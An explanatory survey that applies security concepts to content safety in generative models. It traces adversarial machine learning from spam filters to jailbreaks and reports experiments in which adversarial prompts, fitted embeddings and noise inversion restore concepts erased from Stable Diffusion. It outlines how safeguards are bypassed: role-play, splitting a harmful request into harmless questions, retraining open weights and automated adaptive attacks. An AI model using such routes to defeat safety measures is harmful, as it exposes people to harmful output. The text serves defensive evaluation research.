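# Security thinking applied to content safety in generative models: what it gains and what it loses

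## What does it mean to treat harmful output as a security problem?

Content safety is the effort to keep a generative model from producing output that people judge harmful. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a very large collection of text or pictures and makes new text or pictures of the same kind. Developers try to prevent outputs such as sexual images of real people made without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII), child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and instructions for building weapons.

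Researchers often describe content safety in the language of computer security. Many papers have a "Threat Model" section, which states what the defender protects, from whom, and what that opponent knows and can do. *SafeGuider* (2025), a paper on a safeguard for image generators, describes an "adversary" who wants unsafe pictures and a "model governor" who wants to prevent them. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) uses the same two parties.

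Calling harmful output a security problem assumes an adversary who could cause it. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), an American report on computer security, contrasts two rules for keeping a service running. One requires that a terminal, such as a cash machine, be down for less than ten minutes a month on average. The other requires that nothing an ordinary user types can make the system stop serving somebody else. Only the second is a security rule, because it supposes a person whose actions could bring the system down. The report argues that security planning has to rest on "a real adversary, not on a probabilistic model of nature".

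The same difference applies to image generators. Suppose one returns a nude for one in every 100,000 ordinary prompts, which is a low failure rate. If someone finds a prompt that produces a nude every time and posts it on a forum, that rate no longer predicts how often the generator will produce nudes.

### How the models produce output

Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and adjusts a network until it can estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the program reverses this process, starting from pure noise. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers. The main network uses those numbers to estimate the noise, and the program subtracts some of it. The program repeats this, often a few dozen times, until a picture is left. Newer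 "few-step" models need only a handful of rounds.

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical course of training. The model first learns to predict the next token in raw internet text. It then trains on sample answers, and after that on human judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers use the later stages to try to curb harmful behaviour that the model picked up in the first.

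Both kinds of model generate output using weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, rather than by looking things up. A diffusion model has no folder of nude pictures that an engineer could delete, and many of the weights it uses to turn noise into a naked body also help it draw swimmers, wrestlers and babies.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful output. The earliest place for one is the training data, where the developer can, for example, leave out nude pictures. Mistakes at this stage are expensive to correct because the developer may have to retrain the model.

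A developer can also change the weights of an existing model. Refusal training does this to teach a language model to decline certain requests. Concept removal also changes the weights, but it aims to make the model unable to produce a given kind of content at all. It is usually called concept erasure in image models and unlearning in language models.

One filter outside the model may reject a prompt before the model receives it, and another may check the generated image or text before the user sees it. Beyond these filters, the company that runs the service monitors accounts. It records what each account requests and can suspend customers who repeatedly ask for prohibited content.

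How many of these places a developer can use depends on how it releases the model. A company may host the model and let people query it over the internet, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the weights are published, the provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs stay with the provider. Changes to the training data and the weights do carry over to the downloaded model, but whoever downloads it can change the weights again.

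### The security terms at a bank's login page

Security vocabulary is easiest to learn from a case it was made for, such as a bank that lets customers manage their accounts through a website. The *assets*, the things worth protecting, are the money and the records of who owns it. The National Research Council groups what people want from a secure system under three headings. *Confidentiality* is control over who can read information. For example, only the customer should know her PIN. *Integrity* means that information and programs change only in a specified and authorised manner, so only a valid transaction can change a balance. *Availability* means that authorised users can access the system when they need it.

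A *security policy* defines which states or actions of a system are forbidden. For a bank, the policy might be that only the account holder may move money out of an account. The *attacker* is a thief, and his *capabilities* are what he can see and do. He can open the bank's public website from anywhere and knows a customer's email address, but he cannot read the bank's database.

NIST's glossary of security terms defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. For the bank, these include the login page, the phone app, the password reset form and the call centre. Suppose the reset form sends the customer a four-digit code and then accepts any number of guesses. That is a *vulnerability*, which the glossary defines as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. CERT/CC, a centre that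 coordinates the handling of software flaws, notes that such weaknesses can enter at any stage from design to deployment.

The *exploit* is what takes advantage of the weakness, in this case a short program that tries all 10,000 codes. The *patch* is the change that closes the flaw. Here, the form now locks after five wrong guesses, which cuts the thief's chance of success from certainty to one in 2,000. A careful bank also delays large transfers to new recipients and alerts the customer, so that a thief who beats one safeguard still faces others. Security engineers call this layering *defence in depth*.

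In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a system "must not require secrecy", as *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates it, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Security should depend on the key. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas draws a general lesson for security: any secret is a place where a system may break, so a designer should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace. The bank should therefore assume that the thief knows about the five-guess lock. The lock works anyway, and a customer can change a stolen password in a minute, whereas the bank cannot redesign its login system that fast. The bank may still keep its design private, but it should not rely on that secrecy.

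### The same terms for an image model

Suppose a company sells subscriptions to a text-to-image model. Before launch, its engineers changed the weights so that the model would no longer draw naked people, and added one filter for prompts and another for finished pictures. The table applies each term to this example.

| Term | Bank login | Image model with nudity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Money and account records | Unclear |
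| Security policy | Only the holder moves money | No nude pictures |
| Attacker | A thief | Anyone who wants a nude picture, subscribers included |
| Capability | Uses the public website | Types prompts; with published weights, reads and changes the model |
| Attack surface | Login page, app, reset form, call centre | Prompt box, picture upload, any published weights |
| Vulnerability | Unlimited guesses at a code | Whatever lets some prompt produce a nude |
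| Exploit | A program that tries every code | The prompt itself |
| Patch | A lock after five guesses | More training, or a new filter rule |
| Defence in depth | Lock, delay, alert | Prompt filter, altered weights, picture filter |
| Kerckhoffs's principle | The thief knows about the lock | The attacker knows the removal method and the filters |

Some rows fill in well, and researchers find them useful. Capability is the best example. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), which studies fast image models, mainly assumes an attacker with black-box access, who controls only the prompts. For its adaptive attacks, which are tests designed with knowledge of the defence, it also considers attackers with white-box access to the text encoder and to the full weights. Readers can then tell what kind of attacker a safeguard was tested against. *SafeGuider* follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes an adversary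 who has the model's parameters and full knowledge of the defences in place. Defence in depth also carries over almost unchanged. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) uses the phrase for a system that combines a prompt filter, an image filter and safety training inside the model.

The attack surface is also harder to define than it first appears, because it depends on where the system's boundary is. The prompt box is clearly a point of entry, but a forbidden picture leaves the system through the same output channel as every permitted one. Once the company publishes the weights, attackers can run the whole model on their own machines, and it is no longer clear where the boundary is.

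The asset being protected is harder to name. If a subscriber gets a nude picture out of the model despite its safeguards, nobody has read a secret, the weights are unchanged, and the service still runs for everyone else. This could count as an integrity violation, since Vassilev and colleagues use that term for cases where an attacker forces a system to perform against its intended objectives. Instead, they added "misuse enablement" as a new category alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. It covers attackers who deliberately get around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

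That definition depends on the owner's restrictions and does not specify which harms they are meant to prevent, so it can be used for many kinds of misuse. Oddly, it also implies that a model released without restrictions cannot suffer this kind of attack, however harmful its output. This leaves unclear whether the defender is protecting the restrictions or the people they exist for.

Those people are often outside the system. If the subscriber uploads a stranger's holiday photograph and gets back a picture of her naked, the harm falls on the stranger, who has no account and never agreed to any terms of service. With imagery of this kind, Zhang and colleagues write, "the generated artifact is itself the harm", and others can remake it and post it again after a platform has taken it down. The bank's victim is a customer whom the bank may have to reimburse, so the bank has its own reason to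 keep thieves out. The image company's threat model gives it no such reason to protect the stranger. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that safety and security protect in opposite directions, which raises the question of whether methods developed to protect an owner's system can protect someone outside it.

The attacker may be a paying customer. A login page is meant to keep out people using someone else's account, but it doesn't stop account holders from misusing their own. The National Research Council observed that technical measures can stop employees from doing what they have no authority to do, but not from doing what their jobs entitle them to do. A subscriber is likewise entitled to type prompts and receive pictures, so a forbidden act differs from an ordinary one only in the content of the picture.

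A model can produce harmful output without an attacker, as when a user asks for a family on a beach and the model returns a nude. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) reserves "security" for protection against adversarial compromise and uses "safety" for the wider aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes, including those caused by innocent errors. By that usage, the beach picture is a safety failure but not a security breach. *What Concepts Lie Within?*, however, includes in its threat model the task of preventing risky pictures under "both naive and adversarial prompts", which it gives to a model governor, even though a naive prompt has no obvious attacker.

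A computer can check the bank's rule by comparing a password with a stored record, but a policy such as "No nude pictures" requires a judgement about each picture, and people will disagree about a Botticelli, a breastfeeding mother, a medical diagram or a sheer dress. *What Concepts Lie Within?* treats "risky content" as an operational concept that the model governor defines to suit the deployment, and does not claim a universal definition. The same picture could therefore be a breach at one company and an ordinary product at another. In experiments, software often makes this judgement. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) screens the pictures for its training set with automatic tools such as NudeNet, a nudity detector, and discards any that fail. It remains open who should write the rule and how far a detector can stand in for it.

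The reset form's weakness was in one identifiable place, and there were 10,000 possible codes to guess. The image policy requires that no prompt of any length, in any language, lead to a nude picture, and nobody can try every prompt. According to Brooklyn College's *Information Security* lecture notes, a security patch may either remove a vulnerability or merely reduce it, and for an image model the difference is large. *Beyond the Safety Tax* introduces a defence called SafePatch, trained on pairs that match an unsafe prompt with a safe picture. It assumes that the defender does not know in advance which prompts an attacker will use, whereas a software patch usually fixes a flaw that somebody has already found. An engineer who trains the image model to refuse one reported prompt may not know whether she has fixed the flaw or only blocked one path to it.

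## What did a decade of adversarial machine learning teach?

An engineer who blocks one reported prompt without knowing whether a hundred others still work has the same problem that spam filter designers had twenty years ago. Their filters were an early subject of adversarial machine learning, the study of how learned systems behave when somebody tries to fool them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces its founding work to 2004. A simple filter of that time gave each word a weight and blocked any message whose total weight was too high. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past such a filter by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. Designers then tried spreading the weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

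In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers matched the images against known spam and used character recognition to extract the words. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which made them look much like CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter tests that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race, in which each side learns only from the other's last move. They recommend that designers simulate attacks on their own systems before release.

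A simulated attack can also make a detector look safer than it is. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the detector was protected by being nonlinear, meaning that it did more than add up weights. Biggio's group then designed an attack for nonlinear detectors, and Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable. The first attack had rarely worked because it was poorly suited to its target.

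### The bounded problem

Biggio's group came to this work from research on spam and malware. Szegedy and colleagues made nearly the same discovery while studying what features an image classifier had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label and found that the changes were almost invisible, although they had expected the background or the object's shape to alter. Researchers called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and hundreds of papers followed.

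Most of those papers study one problem. Let *x* be a picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let *y* be its correct label, and let *f* be the classifier. The attacker looks for a change *d* such that

|*dᵢ*| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value *i*, and *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*.

Digital pictures usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attacker's limit varies between datasets, but the usual one for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, is 8/255. This lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

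The defender wants weights θ that work well even against the worst allowed change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as choosing θ to minimise the average, over pictures and their labels, of

max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *d*), *y*), taken over all allowed *d*.

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Adversarial training, the most successful defence, follows the formula directly. Each training step searches for a damaging *d*, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier does better on the altered picture.

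*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why such a small change matters, using a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that pushes the total towards a wrong answer, the total shifts by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With ε at 8/255, each change shifts the total by only about 0.03*m* on average, but together they shift it by about 96*m*. On handwritten digits, with a larger ε, adversarial training cut one network's error rate on altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network was still wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%.

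The limit also made experiments easier to run. If a change is too small to turn a frog into anything else, the right answer stays the same, and nobody has to look at the altered picture. A computer can test thousands of pictures, and laboratories can compare scores. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended this as a toy problem with easy evaluation and hoped a solution would carry over to other problems.

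Nobody has solved the problem of adversarial examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard labels 75.28% of pictures correctly after a standard set of automatic attacks. It labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that with larger models and more data, robustness would plateau near 90%. In a small study, they found that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because the attack had altered roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The problem was easy to score because researchers assumed that an attack never changes the right answer, and that assumption is slightly wrong.

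### Did the problem match any real attacker?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) questioned what this research had to do with security. They found well over fifty recent papers that assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Many of the papers cited security as their reason, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attacker would have to keep the change invisible.

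A favourite example in the literature was a stop sign that an attacker subtly alters so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and that a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway. They found real attackers in other settings, with much more freedom to change the image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers are on his side and will tolerate it. Someone who wants to get intimate pictures of a particular person past a website's filter can change anything as long as the person remains recognisable.

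Gilmer and colleagues tested what happens when attackers have more freedom than the standard rules allow. The best defence then available for handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it under the usual limit. When they allowed unlimited changes to the background but kept the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a random line across the picture, without access to the model's weights, and needed a median of six tries to produce an error.

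An attacker may not need to alter a picture, because he can submit ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by raising the error rate on ordinary pictures. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight to give this, and the paper prints his view separately. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one and repeat it, and that a designer should weigh accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defence was worth using only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

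The objection limits what a company can learn about its actual opponents from a robustness score. The bounded problem still has scientific value, and Gilmer and colleagues were content for people to study it for that purpose.

### Defences that passed their own tests

Defences also failed under the rules their designers had chosen. By Gilmer and colleagues' count, three papers co-written by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had shown by mid-2018 that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. The cause was how researchers measured robustness. Finding the worst change to an input that the rules allow is, in general, computationally intractable. Researchers instead run an attack and report how often the classifier still gives the right answer, which overstates the defence's strength if the attack is poor.

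Most of these attacks rely on the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. Some defences made the gradient useless, for instance by making the classifier's output jump erratically when the picture changed slightly. The attacks then failed, although pictures that would fool the classifier still existed and a modified attack could find them. Carlini, Athalye and Wagner found this problem in most of the defences they examined from the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Carlini (2018) mentions in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that their paper won a best-paper award. The advice on that page later grew into a 20-page guide with many co-authors.

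Much of the advice is to test each defence with adaptive attacks designed specifically for it, as Kerckhoffs's principle would suggest. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether better-tested defences were more robust. They picked thirteen from recent leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of ideas, and attacked each with the white-box access it was meant to withstand. They got around all thirteen, reducing accuracy substantially below what the original papers had reported. Most of the defences added no robustness. Almost all of the original authors had run adaptive attacks, but they had often reused one designed against a different, earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues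 needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They contacted the team behind every defence, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, found that only three of the thirteen papers had not tried an adaptive attack, which he thought was a big improvement. He was more troubled that the defences had failed in the same way as earlier ones. Several papers had argued at length that their results did not come from obstructing the gradient, and he judged all of them wrong. He blamed the difficulty of the work and a shortage of qualified reviewers for the fifty to a hundred such defences that arrive at each major conference. He also blamed incentives, since a researcher who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try hard to break it when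 breaking it would leave nothing to publish.

That last problem explains why a rule requiring adaptive tests was not enough, since an author could run the test without wanting the attack to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues also insisted that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own. AI agents have weakened that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had agents attack image-classifier defences autonomously, and the strongest combination broke 87% of the homework-style exercises and 37% of the real defences.

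### The same problem with a generative model

By then most of the field had moved on to language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue that researchers left one unsolved problem for others that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr had broken many of the earlier defences.

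The change is easiest to see with the two problems side by side. Let *M* be a generative model, *p* an input, and *J* a judge that returns 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The attacker now looks for

any *p* such that *J*(*M*(*p*)) = 1.

For the company whose image model should never draw nudes, *p* is whatever a subscriber types and *J* might be a nudity detector. For a chatbot, *p* is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse.

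| | Bounded image problem | Jailbreak problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A picture with a known label | None |
| Limit on the attacker | 8/255 per pixel value | None on the input; with published weights, none on the model either |
| Success | The label is wrong | A judge calls the output harmful |
| Search for attacks | Follow the gradient | Largely trial and error |
| Cost of a defence | Accuracy lost on a fixed test set | Usefulness lost on any task |
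| What the tester attacks | A fixed model | Often a service that its owner keeps changing |

The new problem has no *x* and no *y*. A classifier's right answer depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog doesn't reveal a flaw, and a limit on *d* makes sense. A developer wants a chatbot to withhold bomb-making instructions whatever the user types, so there is no original input for an attack to stay close to. A researcher could once report that a classifier kept three quarters of its accuracy against changes of up to 8/255, and another could try to beat that figure. For some defences, researchers could even prove that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. When an attacker can use any input, there is no comparable measure of size, so nobody can say how much a defence withstands.

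Whether an attack succeeded has also become a matter of judgment. The judge, *J*, is usually another language model, which makes mistakes and which an attacker may also fool. Even a perfect judge would leave some cases unclear. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful and the formula counts it as an attack, but the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed rule for which inputs should count.

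Searching for attacks is harder on language models than on image classifiers because text comes in separate tokens. A program can make a pixel 3% brighter, but words don't allow such small changes, so the gradient is a much poorer guide. Automated attacks on image classifiers used to beat anything a person could devise. Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that skilled people still found the worst cases in language models more reliably than programs did. Without an automatic way to find strong attacks, defenders can train only against the ones that people have already reported.

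Attackers can also now retrain the model if its weights are open. In the old problem, even a white-box attacker could only read the weights. Letting him change them would have been pointless, because anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it. But someone who wants harmful text from a generative model doesn't care if retraining damages it in other ways, so retraining becomes a real attack. A defence against it has to hold for every input and every altered version of the model.

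Rando and colleagues find similar losses in problems that don't require judging harm. One is membership inference, determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. With a small, known dataset, a researcher could retrain the model without that text and compare the two models. A language model may learn the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and fan discussions without being trained on the book, and retraining it to check can cost millions of dollars. Unlearning has also become less clearly defined, as its target has grown from single data points to whole topics.

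### Is the harder problem the right one?

One of the four opposing views the paper sets out is that the field has finally begun to study real security instead of a toy problem. Gilmer and colleagues' objection supports this view, since the real attackers they found had no 8/255 limit. Rando and colleagues accept that researchers could invent artificial limits for jailbreaks, such as a fixed number of added words, and that most have preferred to study unrestricted attackers.

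According to another view, jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas an image classifier must output the label "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. But a developer would struggle even to define the outputs to avoid, because the same knowledge can take many forms and a user can split a harmful request into individually harmless questions.

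Some people think that enough layers of protection around the model, and some secrecy about how they work, will make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but object that outsiders cannot test them properly and that other branches of security have suffered serious breaches after shutting researchers out. Another view is that newer models are already harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this is true of the average attempt, but that most models will still produce harmful output for a determined attacker, and rare successes matter more as models become more capable.

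Rando and colleagues conclude that this kind of research has at least two good purposes, and that a paper should state which one it serves. One is to expose a weakness in a system that people use, and a loose definition of harm is enough for that if the danger is clear and immediate. The other is to understand why models fail, and for that they recommend small, formal problems like the bounded one. They add that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully limited problems, they have little hope with vague ones.

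That last inference is stronger for a model on its own than for a service, because a company that runs a website has remedies that the formula leaves out. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the company could manage with a weak classifier if it banned users at their first forbidden upload or let other users report what the filter missed. Neither remedy helps once the model's weights are public.

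Javier Rando, the paper's first author, applied a similar standard to jailbreak research in an essay on ICLR Blogposts, the conference's site for shorter pieces. He compared the field to the contest around ImageNet, an image dataset on which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. He complained that too many papers raise the success rate against a known weakness by five percentage points, or invent another fictional scenario when role-play is already known to work. He would accept a jailbreak paper at a main conference if it broke a system whose makers claimed it was robust, revealed a new kind of weakness, or examined a new kind of product. A small variation that gets past the latest patch doesn't qualify, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

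Rando also printed the replies. Some colleagues said that authors are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it. Others said that even minor papers train people and build a community that may later find something better. He largely agreed with both, but still thought that most of that effort would do more good elsewhere. As telling evidence that small improvements have little value, he noted that researchers still test their defences with an early automated attack from 2023, and seldom with its slightly stronger successors. But his standard suits academic papers better than it suits companies. A developer may still learn from a routine variation that customers can get forbidden output today, even if the variation teaches researchers nothing.

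### What the field gained

A decade of work on adversarial machine learning produced little robustness. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared this progress with that of image generation, which had gone in eight years from crude pictures to a convincing corgi on a bicycle in Times Square, and of encryption, where researchers had needed about six years to arrive at a standard he called "basically perfect". He said his own field kept publishing defences "that are broken by undergrads", but had learned how to evaluate a defence correctly, at least when researchers try hard. In an earlier keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he had proposed judging the field by such lessons, and matched each batch of broken defences with what researchers had learned from its failure.

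The most useful lesson is the norm of adaptive evaluation. Under this norm, defenders may choose a narrow threat model, such as an attacker who can send only a hundred queries, but they may not choose which attack that opponent uses. Carlini argued in 2020 that conferences should welcome modest claims about narrow threat models, because papers that claimed strong results against all attackers were generally wrong.

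Researchers did not follow the norm when they turned to language models. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of defences for AI agents, found that most studies still used fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent language-model defences with adaptive attacks and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported rates near zero.

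Adaptive testing is at least becoming easier. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with. The paper proposes that any new defence should, at a minimum, withstand attacks from such agents. Testing would then depend less on researchers who have a reason to go easy on their own defences. Demanding tests can also show which defences work better. *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts its attacks to each defence of an AI agent, found that protections built into the surrounding system held up better than prompting, training or filtering.

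## What happens when concept erasure in image models is tested by an adversary?

Once people download an image model, the developer can't build protections into a surrounding system, so concept erasure has to work through the weights alone. Researchers usually test it by typing the name of the erased concept and counting how often the concept still appears in the pictures. When researchers added an attacker to this test, most methods failed far more often. Nearly all of this work uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open-weight model from 2022 that takes little compute to run.

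### How erasure changes a model

ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, works on the noise estimates that a diffusion model makes while generating a picture. Let *ε*(*z*, *c*) be the network's estimate of the noise in an unfinished picture *z* when the prompt is *c*, and let *ε*(*z*) be its estimate without a prompt. The difference, *ε*(*z*, *c*) − *ε*(*z*), is the prompt's contribution. If *c* is "nudity", this difference moves the picture towards nudity.

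ESD trains a copy of the model to reverse that push. In the notation of Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, training adjusts the copy's weights θ to minimise the average, over the steps of generation, of

‖*ε*_θ(*z*, *c*) − (*ε*₀(*z*) − *η*[*ε*₀(*z*, *c*) − *ε*₀(*z*)])‖².

Here *ε*₀ is the estimate of the unchanged original, and *η* sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original estimates one value in the picture as 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "nudity", so the word contributes +0.3. With *η* = 1, the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and in the trained copy the word contributes −0.3. The generating program multiplies the prompt's contribution, often by 7.5, so typing the word drives the picture strongly away from nudity. But the erasure target includes only the prompt *c*, not other inputs that lead to the same picture.

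UCE, a 2024 method also led by Gandikota, replaces this training with a single calculation. It edits the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. These layers contain matrices that multiply each word's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word. Let *W* be one of those matrices and Δ the change to it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, give the quantity that UCE minimises, which for single words is

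‖(*W* + Δ)*c*₁ − *Wc*\*‖² + ‖(*W* + Δ)*c*₀ − *Wc*₀‖².

The embedding *c*₁ belongs to the word to erase, such as "weapon", *c*\* to a harmless substitute, such as "tool", and *c*₀ to a word the developer wants to keep. The best Δ makes the new matrix map "weapon" to roughly the same output as the old matrix gave for "tool", while changing the outputs for the words to keep as little as possible. A standard formula gives this Δ directly.

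The algebra also shows where such an edit is likely to go wrong. The edit adds Δ*c* to the result for any embedding *c*. If *c* is close to *c*₁, Δ*c* is close to Δ*c*₁, so a harmless word with a similar embedding changes almost as much as the target. If *c* points in a very different direction, Δ*c* may be close to zero, so the edit may hardly change an input that also produces images of weapons.

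Sun and colleagues attribute the damage to other concepts to adding Δ. In a small experiment with pictures of a cat, halving all the weights in these matrices made almost no difference. Rotating a whole layer changed what the pictures showed, and rotating each neuron's weights separately ruined the pictures. Adding Δ changes both the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Their method only rotates whole layers, and it can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

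Receler (Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training to erasure. According to *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), it trains a small number of parameters and searches for prompts that bring the concept back, so that the model also learns to suppress the concept under those prompts.

### Testing more than text prompts

In December 2025, Weng and colleagues compared the three methods by using them to erase the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, from Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each class, they generated 150 pictures by combining each of five simple prompts, such as "A photo of [class name]", with 30 random starting points. The concept reproduction rate is the percentage of pictures in which GroundingDINO, a program that locates named objects, found the erased object.

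| What the tester supplies | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding fitted on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, fitted to slightly altered pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Embedding fitted on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise recovered with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
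| Starting noise recovered with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Without erasure, the model produced the object in 96.1% of pictures under ordinary prompts and 95.0% under adversarial ones. All three methods therefore removed most of the objects under ordinary prompts. Adversarial prompts undid more than half of ESD's improvement but did not change Receler's average.

Receler's average hides large differences between objects. For automobiles, its rate rose from 50.7% under ordinary prompts to 78.9% under adversarial ones, while for cats, deer and horses it fell to zero. Weng and colleagues generated the adversarial prompts with Ring-A-Bell, an existing attack, which they ran in its standard configuration and did not adapt to each defence. Li and colleagues tested Receler on nudity with three attacks. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 20.4% of the time, but two attacks that use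 the erased model to search for prompts succeeded about 65% of the time. The two papers used different concepts and detectors, but the history of adversarial examples would lead one to expect such a gap when a tester moves from a fixed attack to an adaptive one.

Users also give image models inputs other than typed words. Personalisation tools fit a new embedding to a few photographs, so that an invented word can stand for the user's own dog. A fitted embedding can lie anywhere in the input space, including where there is no dictionary word. When Weng and colleagues fitted embeddings on the erased model, which requires white-box access, the erased objects reappeared in about nine in ten pictures for ESD and UCE, and in more than half for Receler. Fitting uses the erased model's own responses, so it can find inputs that the erasure failed to cover.

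In the black-box version, the tester fits the embedding on the original model and uses it on the erased one. The rates were much lower, probably because an embedding fitted on the original ends up near the ordinary word, where the erasure works. Small random changes to the photographs moved the embeddings further from that word, and ESD's rate rose from 41.2% to 74.0%.

The erasure methods did worst against a technique used in photo editing, which runs generation backwards from a finished picture to recover noise from which the model would produce it again. Weng and colleagues did this with pictures of the erased objects, then generated new pictures from the recovered noise with an empty prompt. When they used the erased model for both stages, all three methods failed more than 92% of the time.

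An empty prompt omits the word that the developer trained or edited the model to suppress. When the tester also typed the object's name, ESD's rate fell from 92.9% to 57.5%. With noise recovered from the original model, typing the name cut UCE's rate from 95.2% to 34.7%. UCE edits how the model handles particular words, and with an empty prompt it failed about as often as the original model reproduced the objects. Noise from a different version of the model also works. When Weng and colleagues recovered it with Stable Diffusion v1.5, the rates on erased copies of v1.4 ranged from 78% to 90%.

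These last results are less alarming than the percentages suggest. The tester began with a picture of an airplane and got back a picture of an airplane, much like the chatbot user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. A sufficiently unusual starting point might also encode almost any picture. To address that possibility, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky et al., 2024) measured how probable the starting noise was as well as the quality of the picture. It found that, across many methods and categories, erased models could still produce high-quality pictures of the concept from likely starting points, although an ordinary random draw would rarely hit one.

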